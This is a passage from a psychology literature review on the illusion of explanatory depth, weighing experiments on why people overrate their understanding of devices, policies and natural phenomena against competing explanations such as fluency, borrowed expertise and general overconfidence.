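Against this, they point out that devices whose ratings differed more between the two kinds of photograph in Experiment 1 also tended to differ more between mechanism and function statements in Experiment 2 (a correlation of .32). They reason that a general loss of confidence would not produce this pattern, because it should lower ratings for all devices by about the same amount. But a correlation of .32 means that one set of differences accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the other. It is also uncertain whether the effect of the statements differed between devices at all, since the test for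 this was no longer significant after a standard correction (*p* = .09). Even a general loss of confidence might affect some devices more than others, for example by lowering ratings for a sewing machine but not for a spray bottle.

Zemla and Corral propose giving people difficult maths problems instead of mechanism statements. If people's ratings of devices fell by a similar amount, the difficulty of the questions would be enough to explain the result. Zemla and Corral add that the two explanations could both be true. It is hard to write mechanism and function statements of equal difficulty because people know more about functions, and the second view says this knowledge misleads them.

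Their theory also predicts that if a person understood a device's mechanism better than its function, thinking about mechanisms should raise her rating. Such devices are rare. The example they give is the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device whose precise purpose puzzled even the archaeologists who studied its parts. Nobody has tested the prediction, and testing it would be difficult because learning how a device works usually reveals what it is for.

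The experiment also had no explanation task and no second rating, so it did not measure the illusion. It does show that people's ratings of their understanding depend on what they have just been thinking about.

### Names

People can also easily mistake knowing what a thing is called for knowing how it works. The closest evidence is in *Overestimation of Knowledge About Word Meanings* (Kominsky and Keil, 2014). The paper reports four experiments where children and adults overestimated how well they knew the meanings of ordinary words. Kominsky and Keil call this the Misplaced Meaning effect and attribute it to people underestimating how much they rely on outside sources to settle exactly what a word refers to.

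For instance, someone might use the words "elm" and "beech" all her life and know that they are different trees without being able to say how they differ. She gets by because she could ask a gardener or check a field guide if the difference ever mattered. She knows the words well enough for conversation, just as she knows zippers well enough to get dressed.

The effect was stronger in young children, but adults showed it consistently. In Study 4 of *Overestimation of knowledge about word meanings*, adults accurately judged their ability on another language task, so general overconfidence does not explain the effect.

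Kominsky and Keil's experiments did not test whether this applies to devices. A driver who knows the word "carburettor" may feel that she knows something about engines, but all she knows is that there is a part with that name. To test whether the name affects ratings, an experimenter could invent a device, show all participants the same description of it, and tell only half of them what it is called. If those participants rated their understanding of the mechanism higher, they would be mistaking knowledge of the name for knowledge of how the device works. Until someone runs such an experiment, the evidence for this half of the second view is indirect.

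### Reasons for a policy and how it works

People can know the purpose of a government policy, as they can with a device, without knowing how it is supposed to achieve that purpose. Fernbach, Rogers and colleagues (2013), in *Political Extremism Is Supported by an Illusion of Understanding*, asked people recruited online how well they understood policies such as a flat tax and a cap-and-trade system, in which a government limits total carbon emissions and lets companies buy and sell permits to emit. In Experiment 2, one group then explained step by step how a policy works, while another listed their reasons for their position on it. Everyone then rated their understanding again.

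The ratings fell further among people who had explained a mechanism than among those who had listed reasons. Zemla and Corral take this to suggest that people first rate how well they understand a policy's function and reconsider only when something makes them think about its mechanism. However, they overstate the result when they say that listing reasons did not lower ratings. Fernbach and colleagues found a small but statistically significant drop after people listed reasons, and traced it to participants who could not give any reason for their position. This drop can be explained without any confusion about function, because someone who looks for a reason and can't find one learns that she knows less about the policy than she thought.

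People's reasons for a position on a policy are also different from the policy's function. Fernbach and colleagues note that a reason can appeal to a rule, a value or a feeling. A person who supports cap and trade because "polluters should pay" has given a reason based on fairness without saying what the policy is for. A closer test of the second view would have one group describe what the policy is meant to achieve and the other describe how it achieves it.

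The groups may also have differed in unintended ways. Of the 141 participants, 112 passed an attention check, leaving 47 who explained mechanisms and 65 who listed reasons. If the groups started out at about the same size, many more people failed the check after writing an explanation, which is the more tiring task. Those who remained in the explanation group may have been unusually conscientious, and conscientious people may be more willing to lower a rating.

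The experiment is better known for its claim that explaining a policy makes people's political views more moderate. *Asking People to Explain Complex Policies Does Not Increase Political Moderation* reports three preregistered replication attempts, which found no significant result for any of the key effects, although participants did rate their understanding lower after explaining a mechanism. The drop in rated understanding therefore seems more reliable than the change in political views. The second view doesn't depend on the political change, but it does need both the drop and the contrast between reasons and mechanisms to hold.

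### The worked example in the instructions

Supporters of the first view reply that the standard procedure shows participants what "understand" means. Rozenblit and Keil's participants first study crossbow examples that explain how the crossbow's parts work. Gaviria and Corredor accordingly describe the first ratings as ratings of mechanistic understanding. A participant would have to forget the instructions almost at once to rate her understanding of a zipper by whether she can do up her coat.

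Zemla and Corral accept part of this. They say that the instructions in the standard procedure are clear, so any confusion there must be a mistake people make about their own knowledge. In their own experiments, participants rated how well they understood "how a ___ works" on a scale from "not at all" to "extremely well", which left more room for different readings of the question. Results from that looser question may not carry over to the standard procedure.

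But the reply proves less than it seems. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz gave all their students the same two training examples that Rozenblit and Keil had used, and the wording of the question still made a difference. If the examples had settled what the question meant, adding the words "physical-mechanical" should have changed nothing. Perhaps people follow the crossbow explanation and then drift back to their usual way of thinking after a few items, which would support the second view of the illusion. Or perhaps the examples do settle the meaning, and the new wording works by making people check what they know, which would support Rozenblit and Keil's view. No experiment described here separates these possibilities.

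### Earthquakes and tides

Rozenblit and Keil anticipated this objection and tested it in their Study 10. A can opener is designed for a purpose, but natural phenomena such as earthquakes and tides have none. If people overrate their understanding of devices only because they confuse purpose with mechanism, they should not overrate their understanding of natural phenomena.

The illusion was somewhat larger for devices, but the difference just missed the usual significance threshold of .05 (*p* < .07). According to Zemla and Corral, Rozenblit and Keil concluded that confusing function with mechanism was "a small factor in overconfidence for devices".

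This is the strongest evidence against treating the confusion as the whole cause, but it is less useful for judging how large a part the confusion plays. The difference between devices and natural phenomena may be due to chance, or to something other than purpose. For example, people handle can openers but only hear about earthquakes, and Rozenblit and Keil themselves say that handling a thing makes it feel easier to explain.

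Study 10 also tests only the part of the second view that concerns purposes. Someone asked to rate her understanding of earthquakes can still answer an easier question instead, such as whether she knows what an earthquake is. She knows the name and that the ground shakes and buildings fall, and she may remember that plates are involved. If the easier question can be about a name or a rough outline as well as a purpose, the fact that people overestimate their understanding of earthquakes no longer counts against the second view.

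That defence makes the second view harder to test and brings it closer to the first, since Rozenblit and Keil already say that people mistake a rough outline for knowledge of the levels of analysis below it. The two views still differ over whether a person who rates earthquakes a 5 is claiming to know how they happen or only what they are. Researchers could test this by asking her, right after the rating and before she tries to explain, to write down what she thought the question meant. If she wrote that it asked whether she knows what an earthquake is, the second view would be right about her. If she wrote that it asked whether she could describe how one happens, and she then couldn't, she would have understood the question but overestimated her understanding of earthquakes.

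## Third view: ease and access to others' knowledge pass for understanding

On the first view, people don't check whether they could explain a zipper because checking takes too much work. The third view holds that people instead judge their understanding from cues, signs that often accompany understanding but can occur without it. For example, a zipper may come to mind easily, or a person may know that any engineer could explain one. Either cue could raise her rating of her own understanding from 3 to 5 without helping her write a fuller explanation.

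The idea comes largely from research on memory. According to the studies that Gaviria and Corredor review, people infer what they know from feelings and beliefs, without first searching their memories thoroughly. In one experiment, researchers led people to believe that a word's colour affected how they saw it. This changed people's estimates of how well they would remember the words, although colour didn't affect how many they remembered.

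### Ease and familiarity

Fluency, the feeling of ease, is a sensible cue because familiar things come to mind more easily. It misleads people when the ease has another cause. In one study, people learning a list of words were more confident that they would remember words in large, clear type than words in small type, but they recalled about as many of each.

Familiarity can mislead in the same way. Zemla and Corral describe an experiment in which fewer than half of the participants picked out the one accurate drawing of a US penny from a set of fifteen. In another study, most people, including many experts, couldn't correctly place the pedals, chain and frame of a bicycle. Zemla and Corral suggest that people mistake the ease of recognising a familiar object for understanding it.

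The most direct test of how fluency affects people's sense that they understand how things work used photographs. In *Uninformative Photos Can Increase People's Perceived Knowledge of Complicated Processes*, Cardwell, Lindsay and colleagues (2017) asked people to rate their understanding of 90 processes, such as how rainbows form. Participants saw a related photo for one second before a third of the ratings and a grey box before the rest. The photo for rainbows showed a rainbow, but not how light bends inside a raindrop.

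In the first three experiments, ratings on a six-point scale were 0.16 to 0.19 points higher after a photo. In the next two, participants only said whether they understood each process, and photos raised the share of "yes" answers by about 7 percentage points. Across all five experiments, the effect was small, about a quarter of a standard deviation (*d* = 0.27), but it appeared for most of the processes.

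The photos made people claim more understanding without deepening their explanations. Cardwell and colleagues picked photos that looked unhelpful and asked 100 people to explain processes with and without them. A research assistant who didn't know which explanations had come with photos scored the depth of the explanations on Rozenblit and Keil's seven-point scale, and the two averages differed by only 0.02. When 256 other people rated their own understanding, the same photos raised the ratings by 0.11 points.

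This comes close to showing that fluency enlarges the illusion of explanatory depth, but nobody in these experiments rated, explained and re-rated the same process. In most of them, the researchers told participants that they wouldn't have to explain anything and should go with their gut feeling. Those instructions probably made people rely on ease more than Rozenblit and Keil's participants did, because those participants had just studied worked explanations of a crossbow.

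It is also uncertain whether ease was responsible. In the two experiments that timed responses, participants answered 0.15 to 0.3 seconds faster after a photo, which is consistent with ease. But Cardwell and colleagues acknowledge that people may believe photos help them learn. Alternatively, a photo of a finished rainbow may hide how complicated the process is. *Missing the Trees for the Forest* similarly proposes that people think about things too abstractly to notice the parts.

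Zhang, Newman and Schwarz (2021) tested whether photos make claims more believable because they make thinking easier or because people treat them as weak evidence, and the results favour ease. The claims were comparisons, such as (to invent one) "a macadamia nut is harder than an almond". A reader thinks first about the macadamia and then compares it with the almond, so if ease matters, a photo of the macadamia should help and a photo of the almond should get in the way. If photos serve as evidence, either one should make the claim more believable. In two experiments with 1,200 participants, a photo of the first thing made people more likely to accept the claim, and a photo of the second made them less likely to. However, the experiments measured whether people accepted a claim as true, which is different from feeling that one understands something.

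### The pilot video

One study of this kind concerned a skill. In *Trivially informative semantic context inflates people's confidence*, Jordan, Zajac and colleagues (2022) asked people recruited online to imagine that the pilot of a small plane was incapacitated and that they had to land it. Some first watched a silent, nearly four-minute video of pilots landing a plane. The camera was at the back of the flight deck, so viewers couldn't see what the pilots' hands were doing. A retired airline pilot who had trained other pilots called the video "100% useless".

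Everyone then rated, from 0 to 100, how confident they were of landing the plane without dying and of landing it as well as a pilot could.

| Experiment | People | Question | Watched the video | Did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 198 | Land without dying | 37.8 | 29.4 |
| 1 | 198 | Land as well as a pilot | 25.3 | 15.7 |
| 2 | 582 | Land without dying | 34.2 | 28.8 |
| 2 | 582 | Land as well as a pilot | 22.4 | 19.2 |

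All of these differences except the last were statistically significant. The retired pilot put the real chance of surviving at 10 to 15%, so even the people who hadn't seen the video were overconfident.

The second experiment varied the order of the questions. When people first answered the question about surviving, the video raised their confidence of surviving by about 10 points. When they first compared themselves with a professional, it raised their confidence by less than 1 point. Jordan and colleagues had not expected the order to matter, so the finding needs to be replicated. If it holds, a demanding question can remove the video's effect before anybody attempts the task, with much less effort than having people write out explanations.

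Jordan and colleagues asked people how difficult it was to imagine attempting to land a plane, and those who had watched the video found it no easier than those who hadn't. In the first experiment, the two groups averaged 3.00 and 3.02 on a five-point scale. Among people who had watched, those who found the landing easier to imagine were more confident, and this relationship was weaker among people who hadn't. The video may therefore have made people rely more on how easily they could imagine the landing, although Jordan and colleagues call this speculative. Both groups also thought flying required a lot of expertise, rating it at about 4.4 out of 5 in the first experiment.

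Other experiments have found the same for foreign languages. Jordan, Bernstein and colleagues (2021), in *Increased Semantic Context Inflates Subjective, but Not Objective, Understanding of Foreign Language*, found that people who heard a language with subtitles expected to understand more of it in new situations than people who only heard it, but they did not. *Semantic context produces overconfidence in one’s ability to perform highly specialised skills* reports this overconfidence across 11 experiments on flying and languages, with 3,529 participants.

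### Brain images and physics videos

Zemla and Corral also describe a study by Ikeda and colleagues in which people read about neuroscience findings. Readers rated their understanding higher when the text came with pictures of brain activation than when it came with a bar graph of the same information. Pictures of brains also raised ratings compared with text alone, but didn't improve scores on a comprehension test.

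However, studies of brain images have had mixed results. *Seeing is believing* reported three experiments in which people judged the scientific reasoning in articles to be better when a brain image accompanied them. Michael et al. (2013) then pooled the original data with their own and concluded that a brain image has little or no influence on whether people agree with an article. *Making Sense of Research on the Neuroimage Bias* describes early successes, then failures, then newer studies in which the effect returns under certain circumstances. These disputes are about whether brain images persuade people, whereas Ikeda and colleagues measured how well people felt they had understood. Their result could hold even if the persuasive effect doesn't, but the mixed results are a reason to replicate it.

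A wrong explanation can also leave people feeling that they have understood. In *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, Kulgemeyer and Wittwer (2022) made two videos about force, each a little over two minutes long, with the same voice, stick figures and golf ball. One correctly explained that a force makes an object accelerate and that the ball stops because of friction. The other taught the common misconception that a moving object has force stored in it and stops when the force runs out. The researchers randomly assigned 149 trainee primary teachers, most of whom had done little physics, to watch one of the videos.

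Afterwards the trainees rated their agreement, from 1 (strongest) to 5 (weakest), that the video was correct and clear, that they understood force, and that they needed no further teaching. The average was 1.66 for the misleading video and 1.71 for the correct one, a difference well within chance. But trainees who saw the misleading video chose 34% of the answers that fit the mistaken idea before watching and 65% afterwards. Those who saw the correct video stayed at about 35% on these answers, and their score on the correct answers rose from 45% to 63%.

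Kulgemeyer and Wittwer had predicted that the misleading video would produce a stronger sense of understanding than the accurate one, because its mistake matches everyday experience. The ratings were equal, so the study provides little evidence about whether ease or familiarity raises them. Nobody rated their understanding before watching, so the study also can't show how much either video added. It does show that viewers' sense of understanding didn't depend on whether the explanation was true. Accuracy made no detectable difference to the ratings of Wilson and Marsh's students either.

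### What scientists know

Steven Sloman and Nathaniel Rabb think that people mistake what experts know for what they know themselves. For example, a person who says "we know how earthquakes happen" may mean that seismologists do. Under Sloman and Rabb's community-of-knowledge hypothesis, people divide up knowledge as they divide up work, so a carpenter can rely on a mechanic to know about transmissions, but they fail to keep track of which part of the shared knowledge is their own.

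Sloman and Rabb tested this in *Your Understanding Is My Understanding* by inventing natural phenomena, including a new kind of glowing rock and a weather system that rains helium. Participants read a brief description that did not explain the phenomenon. The researchers then told some of them that scientists understood it and others that scientists did not yet understand it. According to Brown University's *Believing that others understand helps us feel that we do* (2016), the 69 people in the first experiment rated their own understanding at 2.42 out of 7 on average if told that scientists understood the phenomenon and 1.79 if told that scientists didn't.

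The second experiment, with 106 people, added a condition in which scientists understood the phenomenon but the explanation was a government secret. On average, people rated their own understanding at 1.93 when scientists understood the phenomenon and could share what they knew, 1.77 when the explanation was secret, and 1.63 when nobody understood it. Sloman and Rabb conclude that other people's knowledge raises our ratings of our own understanding only if we could in principle access it.

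They also tested two other explanations. People might claim some understanding to avoid looking slow, or they might be rating how understandable the phenomenon is instead of how well they understand it. In the third experiment, 244 people saw phenomena that the researchers presented as either easy or hard to understand. If either explanation were right, this should have changed the effect, since people have no reason to be embarrassed about failing to understand something hard. It did not. In the fourth experiment, with 257 people, the researchers shortened the descriptions and reminded participants that a description is not an explanation. The gap shrank to 2.10 against 1.90 but remained significant.

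*Evidence for a Community of Knowledge Across Culture* has since found the effect in China, for both natural and economic phenomena. The effect is consistent but small. Most participants rated their understanding near the bottom of the scale, so they knew that they didn't understand helium rain. All of the experiments also compared phenomena that scientists understand with phenomena that they don't. Hearing that scientists don't understand a phenomenon may have lowered ratings, while hearing that they do may not have raised them. A group that heard nothing about scientists would show which happened.

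For ordinary objects, there is a further step to take. Nearly everyone assumes that somebody understands zippers, so everybody's first rating may include a little borrowed confidence. But no experiment described here has removed that assumption and then measured the rating drop. One way to do it would be to tell half the participants that engineers still disagree about how some everyday device works. (It would have to be a fairly obscure device.)

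### Searching the internet

A search engine gives people easy access to others' knowledge, and Sloman and Rabb's result with secrets suggests that such access is what makes people feel they understand. In 2015, Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Frank Keil reported that people who had just searched online for explanations, such as how a zipper works, rated themselves better able to explain unrelated topics than people who had not searched. The difference remained even when the people who didn't search read the same explanations. Zemla and Corral cite this research as evidence that people's ratings reflect what they could find out as well as what they know.

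Fisher and his colleagues think that people who search lose track of the boundary between what is in their heads and what is online. This is the community-of-knowledge hypothesis with a search engine in place of the scientists. But searching also differs from reading in that it usually goes smoothly, which might raise ratings through fluency. It also gives people a run of small successes at finding answers, which might make them more confident about questions in general. This last possibility fits fairly well with the fact that the ratings concerned unrelated topics, because looking up zippers doesn't give someone any new access to information about the weather.

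A chatbot could provide both ease and access, since its text is fluent and offers knowledge the user doesn't have, but nobody used one in these experiments.

### What people think they should know

People may also rate their understanding by what they think somebody like them ought to know. Gaviria and Corredor review several findings that suggest this. People overestimate their knowledge of a topic more when a researcher tells them that it falls within their expertise. Graduates overestimate how well they can explain topics from their own degree, such as the laws of thermodynamics, but not everyday topics such as how wifi works. In Gaviria and Corredor's 2021 study, participants overestimated their understanding more for topics that people considered more socially desirable to understand, even after the researchers controlled for how familiar the topics were.

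Their 2024 study tested whether this result would repeat and how the cue works. If desirability acts through a quick, automatic feeling, it should have more influence on people who are short of time or attention. The participants, 255 Colombian college students after exclusions, rated how well they understood eight events or topics in their country's recent history, such as the founding of the FARC guerrillas. Half had four seconds to give each rating while remembering a complicated pattern of squares and two nonsense syllables. The other half had simpler patterns and unlimited time. Each student then wrote a causal explanation of one event, from either the more or the less desirable set, and rated their understanding of it again.

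The illusion itself appeared clearly, with ratings falling by 0.99 points on average (*d* = 0.66), but the 2021 result did not replicate. Ratings fell by about 1 point for both sets of events, and desirability had no detectable effect (*p* = .73). The drop was about 0.35 points larger for students under the heavier mental load, a difference that narrowly missed significance (*p* = .06), and load didn't change the effect of desirability either.

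Gaviria and Corredor give reasons for caution about the failure. The difference in how desirable students found the two sets of events was smaller than in 2021 (a *d* of 0.39 against 0.97), so the test may have been too weak. Students also rated desirability last, after struggling with an explanation, which may have altered their answers. Even the group with simpler patterns had something to remember, so the study had no group without a memory task.

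The study did find smaller drops, and so less overestimation, among students who did better on the memory tasks, scored higher on a short test of reflective thinking, or had taken courses in Colombian history. The result for history courses seems to conflict with the finding about graduates and their own subjects. Perhaps a history course gives students practice at explaining events, as Gaviria and Corredor expected, while a degree also gives people a reputation to live up to.

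Gaviria and Corredor also argue that mental load enlarges the illusion by impairing memory performance. This argument rests on an analysis they ran after the main tests had failed, using a statistical model that fits the data poorly by the usual standards, so it remains a hypothesis for another experiment to test. At present, one set of studies supports the desirability explanation, and one careful study by the same researchers counts against it.

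### Do the cues single out mechanisms?

Rozenblit and Keil found that people's ratings of their own knowledge dropped a lot for devices and little or not at all for capital cities. An explanation of the illusion should also account for this difference, and most of the cues don't do so on their own.

Ease affects judgements about facts as well as mechanisms. The Psychologist describes an experiment in which students in New Zealand and Canada quickly decided whether statements about celebrities, such as "John Key is alive", were true. They were more likely to judge a statement true when they saw a photo of the celebrity, especially if the celebrity was unfamiliar. Familiarity isn't specific to mechanisms either, since the name of a capital city can be as familiar as a zipper.

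The third view has to borrow from the first to explain the difference. Cardwell and colleagues note that people often set fluency aside when they have something more relevant to go on. For a capital city, they can try to recall the name. They have no such quick check for a zipper, so the feeling of ease goes unchallenged until the experimenter asks for an explanation. On this combined account, people would feel the same ease about both but could quickly correct for it only with the capital. Researchers could test this by showing people photos of Canberra before they rate how well they know Australia's capital. If participants had to answer within a second, the photos should raise ratings for the capital about as much as they raise ratings for rainbows. With ten seconds to think, the effect on the capital should disappear.

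One of Cardwell and colleagues' alternatives does predict a difference between processes and facts on its own. If a photo of a rainbow raises ratings by hiding the complexity of how rainbows form, a photo of Canberra should not raise them in the same way, because there is no process to hide in the fact that Canberra is Australia's capital.

If anything, access to other people's knowledge predicts the wrong pattern. Facts are the easiest things to look up, so people who confuse what they know with what they could find out should badly overrate their knowledge of capitals, but they don't. They do overrate their knowledge of word meanings, which Kominsky and Keil attribute to reliance on outside sources, so the effect of access extends well beyond mechanisms. Sloman and Rabb tested only phenomena that need explaining. Their participants never rated how well they knew a fact that scientists had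 established, so the experiments can't show whether access raises confidence more for mechanisms than for facts.

Social desirability is the weakest explanation here. Most people would be more embarrassed not to know the capital of a neighbouring country than not to know how a can opener works, yet they overrate their knowledge of the can opener, not the capital. Gaviria and Corredor proposed desirability only to explain why people overestimate their understanding of some mechanisms more than others. It might still explain that if the 2021 result holds up.

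## Fourth view: the illusion is general overconfidence

On the fourth view, someone overrates her knowledge of how a zipper works because she overrates her knowledge of most things. The other views give reasons specific to the zipper, such as that her knowledge of it is hard to check, that she misreads the question, or that she knows engineers understand zippers. If the fourth view is right, failing to explain the zipper should make her lower her ratings of her knowledge of other things too.

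Roeder and Nelson found early signs of this in unpublished studies from 2015. After people explained how a national flat tax might work, they claimed less understanding of how to introduce merit-based pay for teachers. Roeder (2016) reports several such experiments in a Berkeley dissertation, *The Disparity Between What We Know and How We Communicate*, and infers that one process inflates people's ratings whatever the subject. But Meyers et al. point out that Roeder and Nelson got mixed results on whether explaining a topic lowers its rating more than explaining a different topic does, and that they had no group that explained nothing.

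### One explanation, six ratings

In Meyers et al.'s Experiment 1, 240 people recruited online rated how well they understood a zipper, a speedometer, a piano key, a helicopter, a sewing machine and a quartz watch. Each person explained one of these and then re-rated all six. Researchers usually ask people to re-rate only what they have explained, so they can't see whether their other ratings have fallen.

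The other ratings did fall, by an average of 0.54 points, compared with 0.39 for the device people had explained. Meyers et al. warn against concluding that explaining a different device generally lowers a rating more than explaining the device itself, because some devices lost more when people explained them and others lost more when people explained something else. People who had explained the zipper didn't change their average rating of the quartz watch.

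The usual account of the rating drop is that explaining something exposes gaps in what one knows about it. This could extend to related devices, since someone who can't say how a sewing machine locks a stitch might realise that she can't say how a zipper's teeth lock either. It is harder to see how explaining a zipper would expose gaps in her knowledge of piano keys. Meyers et al. therefore asked participants how similar each pair of devices was, and found no sign that similarity affected the size of the drop. The test was not very sensitive, though, because people rated general resemblance rather than similarity in how the devices work, and the average for every pair was between 3.3 and 4.1 on a five-point scale.

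### A paragraph about a bedroom

People might lower their ratings simply because they are rating the same things again. To check this, Experiment 2 (327 people) added a control group that did everything except explain. Instead, they copied out a description of a bedroom, which was about as long as a typical explanation and was shown as an image so that nobody could paste it.

Experiment 3 (264 people) repeated this with more varied topics. It kept the zipper and speedometer and added how snow forms, how earthquakes occur, how legal immigration affects the US job market, and how trade with China affects the average American.

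| Experiment | What people re-rated | People | First rating | Second rating | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The item they explained | 240 | 3.99 | 3.60 | 0.39 |
| 1 | The other five items | 240 | 3.99 | 3.45 | 0.54 |
| 2 | The item they explained | 156 | 3.47 | 3.11 | 0.36 |
| 2 | The other five items | 156 | 3.47 | 3.03 | 0.44 |
| 2 | All six, after copying | 172 | 3.56 | 3.37 | 0.19 |
| 3 | The item they explained | 119 | 4.07 | 3.86 | 0.21 |
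| 3 | The other five items | 119 | 4.01 | 3.59 | 0.42 |
| 3 | All six, after copying | 145 | 4.10 | 3.95 | 0.15 |

People who copied the paragraph lowered their ratings too, by roughly half as much as the explainers in Experiment 2. They had learned nothing about helicopters and had not failed at anything. The part of a drop that researchers can credit to explaining is therefore what remains after subtracting the control group's drop:

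effect of explaining = drop among explainers − drop among people who only rated twice

In Experiment 2, this leaves 0.17 points for the item people explained and 0.25 for the others. In Experiment 3, it leaves 0.06 and 0.27, respectively. These are small effects on a seven-point scale, and 0.06 is close to zero.

The figures for explained items are also imprecise, because each person explained only one. If individual drops varied as much in Experiment 3 as in Experiment 1, the average for 119 people would have a standard error of about 0.12 points, so the true effect could easily be zero or 0.25. Meyers et al. chose their sample sizes to detect a drop within one group of people. A comparison of two groups needs many more. (Their published effect sizes are not a better guide than the raw points. For the unexplained devices in Experiment 2 they give a *d* of 0.44, but dividing the drop by the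 spread of the ratings gives about 0.33.)

The explanation groups also ended up smaller than the copying groups, so, as in Fernbach and colleagues' policy experiment, the people who stayed may have been unusually conscientious. Meyers et al. respond that the imbalance was worse in Experiment 3 but the effects were smaller. This is somewhat reassuring, but four of the six topics had also changed, so the comparison doesn't settle whether dropout inflated the results.

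Even with these doubts, explaining one item, such as a zipper, seems to make people a little less sure that they understand others. The evidence for this is fairly strong. Confidence about the unexplained items dropped in all three experiments, and in both experiments with a control group the drop was more than twice as large as the control group's.

### Why a second rating can be lower than the first

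The copying group's drop needs a separate explanation. Participants may simply have had second thoughts. A participant gives a quick impression the first time she sees "sewing machine". When she sees it again, she may try to picture the inside of the machine and find that she can't. Researchers who study reasoning use this effect deliberately by asking for a fast answer and then allowing unlimited time for a second, which often differs.

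An experiment by Johnson and colleagues fits this possibility. *The Transferability of Explanation-Induced Knowledge Reassessment* (Wilson and Marsh, 2024) reports that people in the experiment who only reflected on how well they could explain a device lowered their ratings, though by less than people who wrote the explanation out. Reflection lowered ratings more for complex devices, such as a vacuum cleaner, than for simple ones, such as Velcro.

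Conversational norms could have the same effect. A participant who is asked the same question twice in ten minutes may suspect that something was wrong with her first answer, conclude that she exaggerated, and lower her rating to be cooperative. Shrout and colleagues have documented that people also tend to give higher ratings the first time they answer a subjective question than on later occasions, even when nothing has happened in between.

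A participant may interpret the rating scale differently the second time, which is a different kind of problem. At first she may take "how well do you understand this?" loosely. After the researcher asks her for a chain of steps in which each one causes the next, she applies that stricter standard to her second rating. Her rating then falls even though her opinion of her own knowledge hasn't changed. This resembles the confusion that Zemla and Corral describe, and the explanation task corrects it.

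A copying group can't rule this out, because the people who copy are never asked for a causal chain. To address it, Meyers et al. told everyone in Experiments 2 and 3, before both ratings, that understanding meant being able to state precisely how each step causes the next. In Experiment 1 they gave no such definition and also left out the crossbow examples.

Experiments 1 and 2 used the same six devices. People who received the definition started about half a point lower than those who did not (3.47 against 3.99), but their rating of the device they explained fell by almost as much (0.36 against 0.39), which is not what the second view predicts. Silk-Eglit and Kurtz, however, found that a more specific question did shrink the drop. Their comparison is stronger because they assigned the two wordings at random within one experiment, rather than comparing separate groups of online volunteers.

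Rating twice doesn't always lower ratings. Meyers et al. note that earlier control groups usually showed no drop, including the group in Zeveney and Marsh's experiment that listed characteristics of mental disorders. The size of the effect probably depends on the items, the instructions and the filler task, so a researcher can't take the 0.19 from Experiment 2 and subtract it from the drop in another study.

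### Six attempts in a row

Wilson and Marsh ran their 2024 study before they knew of the work by Meyers et al., and they kept closer to the original procedure, including its worked examples. Their students rated twelve household devices. Each student explained six of them, re-rating each device right after explaining it, and then re-rated the six they had not explained. Half the students explained one set of six and half explained the other, so differences between the devices can't account for the results. After exclusions, 69 students remained.

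Ratings fell from 4.12 to 3.40 on average, and they fell more for the devices that students had not explained. The two sets started about level, and if both started at 4.12, the averages that Wilson and Marsh report imply drops of roughly 0.5 points for explained devices and 0.9 for unexplained ones. Meyers et al. had told readers not to trust this pattern in their own data, but here a direct statistical comparison supports it.

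Wilson and Marsh suggest that students may have overgeneralised, losing confidence in everything similar after giving explanations they knew were poor. But the order of the tasks is a simpler possible explanation. Students re-rated each explained device after between one and six attempts at explaining, but always re-rated the unexplained devices after all six. If each failure lowers confidence a little, ratings will fall most for the devices re-rated last. Mixing the unexplained devices in among the others would show whether order matters.

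The study also lacked a group that rated twice without explaining, so re-rating could in principle account for the whole drop for unexplained devices, although that drop of 0.9 points is several times what the copying groups lost. Calling the drop an overgeneralisation also assumes that the ratings fell too far. A student who lowered a toaster's rating from 5 to 4 without explaining it may have deserved a 3. Nobody tested how well students could explain those devices, so the new ratings may have been more accurate than the old ones.

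### Many illusions or one

Meyers et al. consider two models that could explain why the doubt spreads. In the first, a person has separate illusions about how well she understands zippers, snow and trade with China. Failing to explain zippers makes her suspicious of her other ratings, which exposes the other illusions too. In the second, she makes a single error, overestimating her own knowledge in general, which raises every rating she gives.

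If people have many separate illusions, each still needs a cause, possibly the difficulty of checking, a misread question or borrowed knowledge. The spread of doubt would then show how people discover their illusions, but not what caused them. If people instead have one general overconfidence, these causes have much less to explain.

The strongest evidence against one general overconfidence is that Rozenblit and Keil found a drop in people's ratings of how well they understood mechanisms, but little or no drop for facts and procedures. Someone who overrates everything she knows should also overrate how well she can describe cooking pasta. The same contrast counts against the idea that rating twice produces the whole drop, since people also rated their knowledge of procedures twice.

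Defenders of general overconfidence can respond by citing Roeder's dissertation, which reports that the illusion holds for difficult explanations but not for easy ones. Cooking pasta is easy to describe, so even an overconfident cook will describe it well and have no reason to lower her rating. Perhaps the difference Rozenblit and Keil found came from difficulty rather than the kind of knowledge. Researchers could test this with difficult procedures, such as replacing a car's timing belt, and easy mechanisms, such as how a doorstop holds a door. If difficulty is the cause, ratings should fall for the timing belt but not for the doorstop.

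Another way to separate the two models is to have people explain a mechanism and then re-rate how well they understand a procedure, such as cooking pasta. If one inflated self-image lies behind all the ratings, the pasta rating should fall along with the others. If each illusion is separate, the pasta rating should hold, because people don't overestimate their understanding of pasta in the first place. Roeder included procedures in some experiments, but Wilson and Marsh judge that the results don't allow strong conclusions.

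In a doctoral thesis, *A Two-Effects Model of Explanation on Exposing the Illusion of Understanding*, Meyers (2024) also tested other kinds of knowledge. In Experiment 5, people showed no illusion for common procedures, which agrees with Rozenblit and Keil. Experiment 6 added procedures to the design with a copying group, but participants showed no illusion of any kind. Without a drop for the mechanisms, there was no doubt that could spread to the procedures, so the experiment doesn't distinguish between the models. Still, neither model predicts that adding familiar procedures to the list would make the illusion disappear. Perhaps easy items remind people that they can explain some things, but that is only a guess.

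In Experiment 4, people showed the illusion for familiar film plots, where Rozenblit and Keil had found little or none. If this result holds up, the illusion is less specific to mechanisms than it seemed, and people may overrate their grasp of causal chains in general. The original contrast between plots and mechanisms had appeared to rule out that explanation.

Meyers ends up favouring a combination. On the two-effects model, failing to explain something temporarily makes people both notice the gaps in what they know about that item and feel less knowledgeable about most other things. In the thesis, Meyers supports this with an analysis in which ChatGPT scored the quality of people's explanations. People lowered their ratings more when their explanation fell further short of what they had claimed to understand, but only for the item they had explained.

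Wilson and Marsh similarly found, as in their earlier study, that students' sense of completeness and the number of causal links predicted the drop for explained devices but not for unexplained ones. Two research groups using different measures have thus found that the quality of an explanation matters for the item explained, but not detectably for other items.

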